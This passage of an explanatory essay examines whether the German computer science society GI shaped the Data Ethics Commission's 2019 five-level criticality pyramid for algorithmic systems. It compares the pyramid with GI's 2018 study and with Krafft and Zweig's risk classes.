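# The Gesellschaft für Informatik and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 2018–2019

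## The commission, its members and the place of computer scientists in it

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a body of 16 experts that the German federal government appointed in July 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). On 23 October 2019 it delivered its final report, the Opinion (Gutachten), which has 240 pages and 75 recommendations. About half of the recommendations concern data, and the rest concern software that makes or shapes decisions. For such software, the commission proposed a five-level scale on which legal duties increase with the harm a system could do. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German society of computer scientists, had produced its own study of such software in 2018, and at least one member of the commission held an honour from the society. GI may therefore have influenced the proposal, but these two facts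 are far from enough to show how much.

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) was founded in 1969. In an introduction for students, it calls itself the largest professional society for computer science in the German-speaking countries and reports 17,000 members, 230 corporate members, 14 sections and more than 150 special interest groups. *Informatik und Gesellschaft*, a leaflet from one of the sections, puts the membership nearer 20,000. GI is a registered association, not a public body, and much of its advice to government takes the form of outside comment. A typical example is the 2020 press release *GI kritisiert geplante Pflicht zur Passwort-Herausgabe*, in which a GI working group attacked a justice ministry plan to make handing over passwords compulsory. GI also writes commissioned studies, including the 2018 study for the Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen (SVRV), the justice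 ministry's advisory council on consumer affairs.

### The mandate

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, Germany's governing parties, the CDU, CSU and SPD, promised to set up a data ethics commission promptly. It was to propose a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation within one year. The parties wrote that answers to the ethical questions could "add impetus to the process of digital evolution" and help to settle social conflicts over data, according to the translation on the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* page.

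The interior ministry and the ministry of justice and consumer protection were the lead ministries for the commission and ran its secretariat together. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist who sat on the commission, later described its work in *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), published in FIfF-Kommunikation, a journal from an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. By her account, the ministries presented the government's key questions (Leitfragen) in June 2018, in three groups covering algorithm-based prediction and decision processes, AI, and data. The ministries asked for ethical guidelines and for recommendations or regulatory options for implementing and supervising them.

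The order of events matters here. The questions are dated 5 June and the government appointed the members on 18 July, so the ministries had made algorithmic decisions a main topic before anyone joined. That the Opinion deals with them at length is therefore no sign of pressure from computer scientists on the commission. (What the ministries had been reading when they wrote the questions is another matter.)

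The interior ministry dates the start of work to 4 September 2018. The justice minister, Katarina Barley, and the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, were to chair the first session, according to the Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon zum Mitglied der Datenethikkommission und des Deutschen Ethikrats* (2018). The commission had little more than a year to work through the whole catalogue of questions. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, became a member in January 2019. In *Alle meine Daten* (2019), a talk he gave twelve days after the handover, he said the questions would have kept the commission busy for five to ten years.

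### Algorithmic systems and criticality

The first group of questions was labelled ADM, for algorithmic decision-making. The term covers the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy, and on what terms. The commission kept the topic but wrote its recommendations for algorithmic systems in general. It did so because, as it explains in the official short version of its Opinion, AI is only one form of algorithmic system and shares many ethically and legally relevant properties with the other forms.

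In her article in FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen counts the whole technology stack as part of an algorithmic system, along with the procedures of the organisation that uses it. Her example is the spam filter. Most people don't know how theirs works, but that doesn't mean they should do without one. The filter moves suspect mail into a folder and the user checks it now and then, which limits the damage. The system as a whole can therefore be tolerable even if the algorithm is opaque. Kelber similarly says that any assessment of an application has to consider the part people play in it.

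The commission also classified decisions by how much is left to a person. In an algorithm-based decision, software informs a human's choice. In an algorithm-driven decision, a human still decides, but the software steers the choice more tightly. In an algorithm-determined decision, the software's output determines the outcome. The distinction matters legally because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The commission wanted safeguards for the other two kinds as well, since in practice such systems can affect people almost as strongly.

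Criticality is the commission's measure of how much harm an algorithmic system could do in its context of use. A spam filter ranks low, while a system that can injure or kill ranks much higher. The type of algorithm does not determine the ranking, so a simple set of rules could rank above a neural network if its use could cause more harm.

### The sixteen members

The government chose thirteen of the sixteen members as individuals. The other three seats belonged to institutions: the federation of German consumer organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, vzbv), the Federation of German Industries (BDI), and the federal commissioner for data protection. These three could send different people to meetings as needed. GI had no such seat. A computer scientist on the commission might belong to GI, but nobody represented it there as Klaus Müller represented vzbv or Dieter Kempf represented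 BDI.

Both co-chairs came from outside computing. Christiane Wendehorst is a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen held a chair in the ethics and theory of medicine in Cologne. Hansen writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that members with a legal background formed the largest group, clearly outnumbering those whose work centres on information technology, and that few members had a thorough training in ethics despite the commission's name. She thinks the large number of lawyers suited the assignment, which was in large part to propose regulation.

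Lawyers outnumbered computer scientists on the membership list of October 2019. Five members were law professors: Wendehorst, Dirk Heckmann, Mario Martini, Rolf Schwartmann and Thomas Wischmeyer. A sixth lawyer, Paul Nemitz, was a principal adviser in the European Commission's directorate-general for justice. Two members were professors of computing, Wolfgang Wahlster for AI and Sabine Sachweh for applied software engineering. Including Hansen, Kelber and the data scientist Christin Schäfer brings the computing group to five, against six lawyers.

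Hansen reports that the disciplines also used the same words for quite different things, so that a group of this kind needs time at the start to find a common language, and the one-year deadline made that time scarce. Kelber missed this phase because he took over the data protection seat from Andrea Voßhoff four months after the commission began. Hansen's slides *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2019), from a talk she gave in Bremen that November, list the seat under both law and computer science, which fits the change from Voßhoff, a lawyer, to Kelber, who trained in computer science. The commission therefore had one computer scientist fewer in its first four months than the final list suggests.

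### Members from computing and their ties to GI

Ordinary membership in the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) leaves few public traces, but offices and fellowships are more visible. The *Bylaws of the German Informatics Society*, in the version that members approved in December 2020, provide for a president and board, a council and a number of groupings. GI also honours individuals as fellows and publishes their names.

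Two documents cover the whole commission. One is the membership list in the short version of the Opinion, which gives each person's main posts as of 10 October 2019. It includes no GI posts. A senior GI office would probably have been listed, since the list names Schwartmann as chair of the Gesellschaft für Datenschutz und Datensicherheit, a data protection association, and Wendehorst as president of the European Law Institute. The list does not show who was a GI member, and it leaves out honours.

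The other document is the list of fellows that the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2016) published two years before the commission started. It contains one future member of the commission, Wolfgang Wahlster, a fellow since 2004. Anyone GI made a fellow in 2017 or later would be missing from it.

**Wolfgang Wahlster** has the only tie to GI that these records establish for the period. He was a professor at Saarland University, had long headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and was leading the steering group for an AI standards roadmap at DIN, the German standards institute. GI honoured him again in May 2019, while he was on the commission, when a jury of 18 AI experts chose him from more than 80 nominees as one of ten formative figures in German AI history. The selection was part of a GI project funded by the federal research ministry. DFKI's *Professor Wahlster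 als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019) confirms that he was a GI fellow and quotes him calling GI "our most important national professional society" (in German). But the award was for his research career, and the release does not mention any advice passing from GI to the commission. The Saarland Informatics Campus' *Wolfgang Wahlster receives the Konrad Zuse Medal* announced a further GI honour for September 2025, six years after the period covered here.

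For the other members from computing, neither list records a link to GI.

Marit Hansen received her diploma in computer science in 1995, according to Internet Policy Review's *Marit Hansen*, and has worked on privacy and security since. She was data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein from 2015 and served on the commission in her own right.

**Sabine Sachweh** taught applied software engineering at the Fachhochschule Dortmund. She was also a spokesperson for its institute for the digitalisation of work and daily life, and co-spokesperson of a family ministry advisory board on digital skills for older people.

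Ulrich Kelber sat on the commission because of his public office. He said he brought the point of view of data protection to its deliberations.

**Judith Simon** is a borderline case as a computer scientist. Her chair in the ethics of information technology at the University of Hamburg belongs to both the computer science and philosophy departments, according to her declaration of interests for the German Ethics Council (*Abfrage Interessenbindungen*). But she calls herself a philosopher on the council's *Judith Simon* page, and the university reports her election to the board of a learned society, the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology.

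**Christin Schäfer** founded and ran acs plus, a small data science company.

At least one of these five has probably been a GI member at some point, since many German computer scientists are, but membership would not be evidence of what they argued for in the commission.

### Meetings, hearings and consensus

The commission met every month for at least two days, behind closed doors, usually in one of the two ministries. Members served unpaid alongside their regular jobs. Kelber recalls that sessions towards the end of the commission's work ran late into the evening, with pleas for the freedom of medical research on one side and for the protection of patient data on the other.

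Hansen writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that the members quickly agreed on general principles but disagreed over details. They worked through the details in use cases, concrete scenarios under themes they had chosen together. According to her slides, they divided these among working groups, partly so that everyone would contribute specialist knowledge, and did not expect every member to master every subject. When work is divided this way, a few specialists, such as computer scientists, may have more say over the technical passages than their number suggests, but Hansen does not report who sat in which group. In July 2019 the whole commission went through drafts of the recommendations at a retreat lasting several days.

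The commission sought views from outside its membership. In February 2019 it held a public conference on self-determination and external control in the age of AI, with invited speakers, and in May a public round table with participants from Germany and abroad. It heard other experts at some of its closed sessions and exchanged views with the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, a commission on competition law, the government's Digital Council and the SVRV.

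It is not established whether GI or any of its officers used one of these openings. Hansen names none of the experts whom the commission heard, and she mentions no submission from GI. The closest thing to a channel was the exchange with the SVRV, which had commissioned GI's 2018 study and could have passed on its findings. Another possible route was through vzbv, for which the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig wrote a report on risk classes in 2019. Both contacts are on record, but there is no record of what was discussed. In her slides, Hansen rules out concrete outside interference in the commission's work, but members could still have read a study and found it persuasive.

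The way the commission adopted its recommendations makes individual contributions even harder to identify. Members reworded the recommendations until everyone found them acceptable enough, then approved them by consensus. Nobody recorded a dissent, which would at least have shown where that member stood, and no recommendation carries a name. The membership record therefore shows only that Wahlster, a GI fellow, served for the commission's whole term and could have put forward ideas he knew from GI. Showing that he or anyone else did so, and that the text changed as a result, would require minutes, drafts or the account of someone who was there.

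Kelber gives such testimony about a different institution, his own authority. In his talk, he says that it had for years demanded more transparency in profiling and scoring, the practice of rating people by their data, and that the commission had now adopted this demand. He has an interest in saying so, and others may have supported the same demand, but he does connect a specific institution's demand to a specific recommendation. Hansen, writing for computer scientists who would have liked to hear of such influence, does not credit GI with any.

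## The expert reports that came before: GI's 2018 study and Krafft and Zweig's risk classes

If GI influenced the commission through a text, it was most likely the study that one of GI's groups wrote for the SVRV in 2018. The study deals mainly with discrimination and with the question of when a machine's decision is correct. The idea of five risk classes comes from Krafft and Zweig (2019). Their report for vzbv, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, proposed sorting systems by the harm they can do and by how easily people can get a second assessment. Krafft and Zweig borrowed the GI study's list of testing methods, but they also wrote that the study distinguished little between levels of risk.

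### GI's study for the SVRV

The study is titled *Technische und rechtliche Betrachtungen algorithmischer Entscheidungsverfahren* (technical and legal considerations on algorithmic decision procedures). Seven members of GI's special interest group on legal informatics wrote it: Georg Borges, Matthias Grabmair, Daniel Krupka, Burkhard Schäfer, Erich Schweighofer, Christoph Sorge and Bernhard Waltl. None of them sat on the commission. This account of the study relies on GI's project page *Verbraucher-Scoring in der digitalen Welt* and on later descriptions of the study, mainly those by the SVRV and by Krafft and Zweig.

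The SVRV commissioned the study, and the justice minister, Katarina Barley, received it at an event on fair consumer scoring. GI gives no date for the handover, but the study was complete by October 2018, when the SVRV published a report that draws on it. Barley's ministry helped to run the commission's secretariat and was in regular contact with the members, but there is no record of whether her officials passed the study on to them. The finished text came too late to shape the government's key questions of 5 June 2018, although the ministry may have known of the project by then.

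GI first announced the project as a feasibility study for an "algorithm law". It was to cover algorithmic decision-making (ADM) that affects consumers, and the authors were to work through two problem scenarios:

- **Discrimination**, by which GI means the use of impermissible criteria, such as religion or sexual orientation in hiring. The authors were to establish which criteria are impermissible and how they come to be embedded in an algorithm.
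- **Correctness**, meaning the conditions under which a machine's decision can count as correct at all.

Both questions concern the quality of a decision. They apply to trivial and serious decisions alike, and answering them does not require ranking systems by the harm they could do.

The authors call on the state to build expertise in algorithmic decisions so that it can enforce transparency duties and run effective tests and audits. A possible "digital agency" would advise decision-makers in companies, public administration and politics, and inform the public. The authors also want more research spanning computer science and law, supported through scholarships, doctorates and further reports.

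The SVRV had already proposed a digital agency in its 2016 report on consumer law, and in 2017 it demanded that companies disclose the parameters of their algorithms to experts at such an agency. GI's group was therefore supporting an idea that its client already held, and a similar proposal from anyone else would not by itself show GI's influence.

### How the SVRV used the study

Scoring means giving a person a number to predict or steer their behaviour. The SVRV's *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018) examines scoring in credit ratings, car insurance and health insurance. The council presented the report at the end of October 2018, according to *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* (Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner, 2018). Gerd Gigerenzer and Gert Wagner were also the report's lead authors. They saw the main problems as a lack of transparency and quality control, supervisors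 without enough staff or equipment, and the danger of a commercial "super-score" like China's social credit system.

GI's influence is documented here. The SVRV thanks the seven authors by name and calls their study a supporting element of its legal argument on how the law can set standards for scores. The two standards it discusses, accuracy and non-discrimination, are close to GI's two scenarios. The council found that Section 31 of the German data protection act sets no minimum accuracy for scores that predict behaviour. The section requires a scientifically recognised statistical method, but any method that does better than a coin toss could meet that requirement.

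The council also took up GI's proposal for a legal right to test systems. A tester varies the inputs to a system, records the outputs and infers from them how the system behaves. The SVRV compares this with the work of Stiftung Warentest, the German consumer testing foundation, which can judge a product by using it, without the blueprint. The right to test matters because publishing source code would help very few consumers, and even specialists struggle to predict from code alone what a complex system will do.

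Two members of the commission were in contact with the SVRV about this report. Christin Schäfer, the data scientist, reviewed the draft, and the council thanks her for suggestions that went into the final version. Mario Martini, a professor of administrative law, is listed among the academics who talked with the council or its staff. Schäfer had therefore read at least a draft of a report that relied on GI's work. But the SVRV doesn't date either contact, and the only influence it records is hers on the council.

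In its one direct request to the commission, the SVRV asked the members to discuss how companies could match scores to the right people more reliably, since mix-ups between people were a known source of error. This request did not concern levels of risk. The council also wanted stricter duties for scoring in "sensitive areas", where providers would have to show supervisors in detail how well their methods work, but this only separated sensitive areas from all others and did not grade them by risk.

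### Krafft and Zweig's two axes

vzbv published Krafft and Zweig's report on 22 January 2019, about five months after the commission had started work. Krafft and Zweig begin with cost. Checking every system closely would take far more effort than it is worth and would hold back innovation, so the degree of control should depend on the consequences for individuals and society. They credit vzbv with having called for proportionate measures in a 2017 paper.

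They assess a system together with its social setting, because the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, a program that learns customers' tastes can choose clothing adverts or sort the news. YouTube's autoplay is tolerable for adults because they can click away from a bad suggestion, which a toddler can't do.

The setting can also reveal harm that nobody suspected. In one survey, 35% of Ryanair passengers who would not pay for seat selection sat apart from their group, against an average of 18% across airlines. The safety problem, beyond the annoyance, became apparent when the Royal Aeronautical Society considered evacuations. Separated families try to reach one another, sometimes against the flow towards the exits, and can slow everybody down.

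Krafft and Zweig's first axis is **potential harm**, which adds up the harm that wrong decisions do to individuals and any harm to society beyond that. A false credit score can stop a family from building a house, and if scores are generally wrong, banks stop lending or sound projects go unfunded. When an upload filter, which blocks suspected copyright violations, removes a user's comment, that user loses little, but if filters block lawful posts everywhere, society may lose an open forum.

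The second axis, **re-evaluation**, measures how easily a person can have a decision reviewed or get a second one elsewhere. Competing providers make this easy if they use different systems. A monopoly makes it hard, but a right of appeal can make up for that. Krafft and Zweig's example is the German income tax assessment, which some states have automated. Taxpayers can't choose another tax office, but they can object and have a human official look at the case.

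The two axes form a risk matrix. Harm grows from left to right, and re-evaluation becomes harder from top to bottom. Product recommendations in online shops belong in the green corner at the top left, since a bad suggestion does almost no harm and the customer can go to another shop. China's planned Citizen Score, as Krafft and Zweig describe it, belongs in the red corner at the bottom right. It would rate citizens' conduct in nearly every part of life, and no one could get a second score.

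But they concede that a system's position in the matrix depends on the viewpoint of whoever places it. The Chinese government would move the Citizen Score well to the left, because it would think the social benefit outweighs the harm. Krafft and Zweig therefore propose a workshop in which all the important parties place a system together and explain their reasons, following a procedure designed to bring them to broad agreement. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on who takes part. A workshop that leaves out the people a system rates could quite easily agree on the wrong class. The matrix does little to prevent this, since the report sets no numerical thresholds for either axis.

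### The five classes

A system's position in the matrix determines which of five regulatory classes it falls into. The requirements accumulate, so a system in class 3 must also meet those of classes 0 to 2.

| Class | What the class adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No standing duties; checks only when there is a suspicion | Clothing adverts |
| 1 | Operators name the quality measure and learning method, explain the system's place in the decision, and provide an interface for black-box tests | Google search with little personalisation |
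| 2 | Operators name the training and input data and let supervisors recalculate the stated quality | Job adverts |
| 3 | Operators open the data and the learning process to expert scrutiny and use only explainable methods | Election adverts |
| 4 | No learning systems, unless a sufficiently large overall benefit is proven | None worked through |

Because all four worked examples are recommendation systems, Krafft and Zweig can show how the duties change with what a system is used for, while the underlying technique stays much the same.

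A system can lose its Class 0 exemption. If a clothing advertiser seemed to show more expensive goods to one group of people, a consumer organization could compare average prices and test whether the difference was due to chance. A proven disadvantage would lead to a new assessment and possibly a higher class.

Class 1 introduces black-box analysis, in which outsiders feed data into a system and study what comes out without seeing the code. As a rule of thumb, a system belongs in at least Class 1 if the decision process it serves is subject to legal requirements. Krafft and Zweig place Google's search engine in this class based on their own data. In 2017 more than 4,000 people donated their search results to a project by the organisation AlgorithmWatch and Zweig's laboratory, and the researchers found hardly any personalisation. The classification covers only the risk of "filter bubbles",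 in which people see only news that suits their views, and it would change if Google began to personalise more.

Krafft and Zweig put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because outsiders can hardly measure how far the company personalises it. They argue that assessors must assume the worst case when information is missing. An operator can therefore end up in a higher class just by being secretive, which gives companies a reason to disclose more than they have to.

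Krafft and Zweig put job adverts in class 2 mainly because of the risk of discrimination. A platform might show certain vacancies only to young people, and a list of the characteristics it uses would help supervisors detect this. Supervisors could also look for proxies, such as a record of drugstore purchases that reveals a customer's sex. Krafft and Zweig checked the job site Stepstone against these duties and found that it published neither its data sources nor its quality measure.

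In class 3, supervisors receive the training data itself rather than a description, and they must be able either to repeat the learning process or to inspect the code. Election adverts belong in this class because a system that favoured one party, even by accident, could do great harm to society, and German broadcasting law already regulates parties' access to airtime. Class 3 systems are also strictly limited to explainable methods. Krafft and Zweig accept linear and logistic regression and single decision trees, if the data are not too complex, but at the time they ruled out neural networks.

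Krafft and Zweig give no worked example for class 4, although the Citizen Score appears in the corresponding corner of the matrix. They leave it to society to decide which systems are intolerable and say that this may require new democratic procedures.

Krafft and Zweig do not derive the number five from the two axes. A division into five classes had so far proved stable in several years of discussions with experts, and they wanted further workshops to test whether it would remain so. Others could have arrived at five levels for their own reasons.

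### Where Krafft and Zweig part from GI

Just before presenting their risk classes, Krafft and Zweig write that both the SVRV's report and GI's study differentiate only a little between the risks of individual systems. They make this criticism in one sentence and have a rival scheme to present, and "a little" allows for some grading of risks. But GI mentions no risk levels in its own summary of the study.

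Registration is one example of the difference. According to Krafft and Zweig, GI's study proposed that operators register every ADM system with a supervisory body, whose form was still to be settled. The clothing advertiser would then have to register just like the election advertiser. Krafft and Zweig see no general need for registration in class 0, but they consider it worth discussing from class 3 upwards.

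On testing they follow GI closely. For class 1 they refer readers to the study's list of audit types instead of writing their own:

- non-invasive audits, which rely on what users report
- scraping, which uses automated queries
- sock puppets, which are invented user accounts
- crowdsourced audits, which rely on recruited users

They add only that their data donation project does not fit any of these types. For class 3 they adopt GI's code audit, in which a supervisor receives a certified copy of the program, but they add that the operator must also hand over the code used for training and that the code must be readable. They point to the French tax software published in 2017, which had more than 17,000 variables and was written in its own language. The authorities supplied no compiler, so outsiders could not test the program until hackathon participants built one.

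Krafft and Zweig also support the agency that GI and the SVRV had proposed. They reject an "algorithm TÜV", a general inspection like the one for cars, because no one can approve a system without knowing where it will be used.

GI's study is therefore weak evidence that GI had its own risk classification. The auditing methods in Krafft and Zweig's report can be traced to GI through documents, but Krafft and Zweig present the matrix as the result of three years of their own research.

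Krafft and Zweig's risk classes would not count as GI's position even if one of them had held a senior role in GI, since they wrote the report for vzbv and treat GI in it as a third party with whom they partly disagree. They mention no role in GI in that report, and *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* lists only the Technical University of Kaiserslautern as their affiliation. It remains open whether either of them was a member of GI or held an office or honour there.

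### Martini's report for vzbv

vzbv also commissioned a report from a lawyer. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, identifies himself on the title page as a member of the Data Ethics Commission. The text is dated 1 May 2019, almost six months before the Opinion. Martini was thus writing for an organisation whose head, Klaus Müller, sat on the commission with him.

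Martini rejects a single rule for all algorithms and wants legislators to match duties to the danger in each field of use. A long chapter discusses criteria for when duties should begin, including the number of people affected, the fundamental rights at stake, and the kind and extent of the harm. He also asks whether a system can shut consumers out of important areas of life and whether they have alternatives, which is close to Krafft and Zweig's second axis. He builds partly on an article he published in 2017, before GI's study appeared.

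Martini does cite that study, under the names of Schweighofer and Sorge without mentioning GI, so at least one sitting member of the commission knew of it by the spring of 2019. But the citation is in a long footnote on the general debate about regulation, among more than a dozen other works, and Martini does not say there what, if anything, he took from the study.

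## The five-level criticality pyramid compared with the earlier proposals

The commission's five levels look much like Krafft and Zweig's five classes. In both schemes, duties grow with the harm a system could do, and the lowest level carries almost none. But the commission dropped re-evaluation as a separate criterion, wanted authorities to approve some systems before use, and did not rule out any learning method as such. Its proposals overlap instead with GI's study on testing, quality requirements and a central body of experts, though GI was not the only possible source for these.

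### How the commission measures criticality

In its English summary, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) breaks a system's potential for harm down into likelihood and severity, without giving a formula for combining them. Severity depends on:

- the rights and interests at stake, such as privacy, life and physical integrity, or protection from discrimination
- the harm to a single person, including harm that is hard to express in money
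- the number of people affected
- the total harm
- the harm to society as a whole, which can go well beyond the sum of individual harms

Likelihood depends on the system's role in the decision, the decision's complexity and effects, and whether those effects are reversible. Both likelihood and severity can also vary with whether a public authority or a company runs the system and, for companies, with market power. The same software could therefore rank higher at a dominant platform than in a small shop.

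The commission assesses the system as a whole, including its training data. A case in Krafft and Zweig's report shows why the data matter. The Canadian company Winterlight Labs sold a test for early signs of Alzheimer's and other neurological diseases. It had trained the software on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and the software learned to associate short pauses before an answer with disease. People less fluent in English also paused, so it wrongly flagged them as ill.

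The commission didn't specify how much harm puts a system on each level. It called the five levels a useful first step and wanted the legislature to write a single assessment scheme for all systems. Krafft and Zweig would leave the placement of a system to a workshop of the parties involved. Neither scheme has numerical thresholds, but the commission's plan would fix the criteria in law before any particular system was discussed.

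### The five levels

The official summary describes the measures for each level but gives no examples. Hansen (2021) supplied some in a talk, *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, two years after the Opinion.

| Level | Potential for harm | Possible measures | Hansen's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or little | No special measures | A controlled spam filter; a drinks machine |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, audits and checks after the fact | Dynamic pricing |
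| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use | Personalised dynamic pricing |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, a live interface for constant supervision | Personalised dynamic pricing by a company with market power |
| 5 | Untenable | A full or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

Hansen lists the pricing examples together for levels 2 to 4, so giving each its own level is an interpretation, though a natural one. The drinks machine probably comes from the full Opinion, since Bitkom, the digital industry's association, already mentioned it in its 2020 comment, *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*.

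**Level 1** is the broad base of the pyramid. Its systems only have to meet the quality requirements that apply to any product, with or without an algorithm. The commission does not estimate how many systems belong here. In German, it writes of no or little ("geringem") potential for harm, while the English summary has "zero or negligible", which would exempt fewer systems. Even at this level, the operator must label a system if people might mistake it for a human being in a way that matters ethically.

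Specific regulation begins at **Level 2**. The commission wanted operators to disclose that they use an algorithmic system and to what extent, and to publish an assessment of its risks, including those unrelated to personal data. The assessment should cover error rates, both overall and for particular groups, because a system that is accurate on average can still perform badly for one group.

At **Level 3**, the commission says licensing "may be justified", which would add control over whether a system may go into use. In a separate recommendation, it calls approval procedures or prior checks by supervisors sensible for levels 3 and 4.

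Level 4 carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. Operators might have to publish the factors in a calculation, their weights, the data and the decision model. Supervisors might also get a live interface for monitoring the system at any time.

**Level 5** covers systems whose potential for harm the commission considered untenable. The commission proposed a complete or partial ban on these systems, so some uses could remain legal. The summary contains no test for when potential harm becomes untenable. The commission lists practices it considers ethically unacceptable in the half of the Opinion about data, such as total surveillance and the deliberate exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but it does not assign them to level 5.

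### Three kinds of decision

The commission's three kinds of decision matter here because a system's part in the decision is one of the criteria for likelihood. For example, a decision on a loan application is algorithm-based if a bank employee considers a credit score alongside the other documents and decides for herself. It is algorithm-driven if she still signs but in practice has little freedom to depart from the score. It is algorithm-determined if the software rejects the application and no employee looks at it.

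The boundary between algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions is hard to enforce because it depends on how much freedom the employee has in practice. Krafft and Zweig expect people to follow the machine more and more as responsibility shifts to it. They point to COMPAS, software that the American justice system uses to predict reoffending. It was wrong about 80% of the offenders it rated as likely to commit another violent crime, but the authorities used it anyway. Krafft and Zweig also see a possible benefit, since an employee who turns down slightly risky customers for fear of blame might lend to them if a score supports the loan.

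Decisions of the same kind can belong at different levels. A drinks machine dispenses a bottle without any human decision and belongs at level 1, while an autonomous weapon that picks its own targets belongs at level 5. The safeguards the commission wanted for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions would therefore vary with risk rather than take the form of a general prohibition like the one in Article 22.

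### The recommendations that rest on the pyramid

The commission wanted to put the scheme into an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, with general rules for every sector. More specific EU and national rules, also based on criticality, would add detail. The commission saw a need for the regulation alongside data protection law because an algorithmic system can cost people money, injure them or discriminate against them without processing any personal data.

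The commission recommended clearer rules on how operators document data sets and models, in how much detail and for how long. For sensitive applications whose software could cause lasting harm, operators would also have to log the program runs. The documentation would have to let supervisors trace where the data came from and what goal the model optimises. The commission also wanted lawmakers to require minimum technical and mathematical quality guarantees, for example on the relationship between the data and the result.

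Supervision would remain mainly with the authorities that already know each sector. A national competence centre for algorithmic systems would give them technical and regulatory expertise. The commission also wanted the government to support initiatives that set statistical standards for tests and audits. Without such standards, an operator could advertise having passed a test that was too weak to reveal anything.

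The commission was stricter with public authorities. It considered their use of algorithmic systems generally sensitive and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment, which in practice keeps most of these systems out of level 1.

In her article in FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen identifies documentation, quality guarantees, audit standards and the competence centre as of particular interest to computer scientists. If the profession shaped any part of the Opinion, these are likely candidates. But she presents them as work computer scientists still have to do, and does not credit the profession with proposing them.

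### Personalised job adverts under both schemes

Krafft and Zweig assign class 2 to a system that decides which users of an online platform see which vacancies. The steps from their two axes to that class are a reconstruction.

On the axis of potential harm, a user loses little by missing one advert but can lose a good deal over a working life by never seeing the better-paid vacancies. Society is also worse off if the system disadvantages a whole group, and this can happen, since advertising systems have shown adverts for better-paid jobs to men more often than to women. On the re-evaluation axis, users can turn to other job sites, which supports a lower criticality class. But they don't know which adverts the platform withheld, so they have no particular reason to look elsewhere and nothing specific to complain about. The middle criticality class therefore seems about right.

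The placement here applies the criteria in the commission's summary, which does not itself assign job adverts a level. The rights it names include protection from discrimination, and the harm of a missed opportunity is hard to express in money. The platform may have very many users. The decision is algorithm-determined, because no human chooses who sees an advert. It is also partly irreversible, because a filled vacancy is gone, although new ones appear. This suggests level 2 for an ordinary job site, though level 3 would be easier to defend for a platform that dominates the market, in line with Hansen's pricing examples.

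Krafft and Zweig number their classes from 0 and the commission numbers its levels from 1, so class 2 is in the same position as level 3. But the risk assessment published at level 2, which includes error rates for different groups, serves much the same purpose as the quality checks in class 2. At level 3 the operator might need permission before showing anyone an advert, and no class in Krafft and Zweig's scheme requires permission in advance.

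### Where the two schemes differ

The commission keeps only parts of re-evaluation. It considers competition through market power but, unlike Krafft and Zweig, does not treat users' alternatives as a separate criterion. Its criterion of reversibility is different from re-evaluation. A diagnosis is easy to re-evaluate because a patient can get a second opinion before an operation, but nobody can undo the operation afterwards.

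The pyramid and Krafft and Zweig's matrix also differ on the right of appeal. In the matrix, it moves a system towards a lower class. The commission wanted affected people to have enough information to challenge a decision, and means of defending themselves against errors, but it treated these as requirements for the operator, and an appeals procedure would not obviously lower a system's level.

Approval before use is probably the biggest practical difference. Krafft and Zweig's objection to a general inspection, that no one can approve software in the abstract, has less force against the commission's plan, which assesses an application in its setting. The plan would still need authorities able to make such judgements in advance, which may be why the commission emphasised the competence centre so strongly.

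The results for news feeds can differ widely. Krafft and Zweig put Facebook's in class 2, although they describe how false news can do enormous damage to trust in democracy while taking only a few seconds of each reader's time. The commission wanted the government to consider measures up to licensing for media platforms that act as gatekeepers. It also recommended requiring them to offer users a balanced selection of content as an additional option. The summary names no company, but Facebook would be an obvious candidate.

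The proposals also differ in what they ban. Krafft and Zweig restrict particular techniques, namely unexplainable methods in class 3 and learning systems in class 4. The commission's level 5 ban can apply to any algorithmic system, learning or not, and the summary mentions no exception for overall benefit like the one in class 4. Below level 5, the commission rules out no technique. It recommends funding research into explainable AI, and it comes closest to class 3 when it notes that public authorities' duty to give reasons for their decisions can limit the use of overly complex systems.

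The commission went further on openness to the public. Krafft and Zweig warn that people who know a system's rules may try to game it, especially when there are few systems on the market and learning to game one is worth the effort. Google, for example, tells website owners in general terms how to rank well, but not in enough detail for phishing sites to manipulate their ranking. At level 4, the commission would consider publishing the factors and their weights. If market power helps to put a system on that level, publication would affect the systems that people have most reason to game. The commission does not discuss this problem in its summary.

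The proposals also differ in scope. Krafft and Zweig deal mainly with learning systems that make decisions about people, so theirs would not cover a drinks machine. The commission's base level is so broad partly because its scheme covers nearly everything that runs on an algorithm.

### GI's themes and the question of citation

The two schemes are closest in wording on harm to society. Krafft and Zweig write that such harm cannot always be derived from the total harm to individuals, and the commission makes almost the same point. The two groups could have reached this idea independently, since it is common in debates about regulation, though the similar wording might suggest borrowing.

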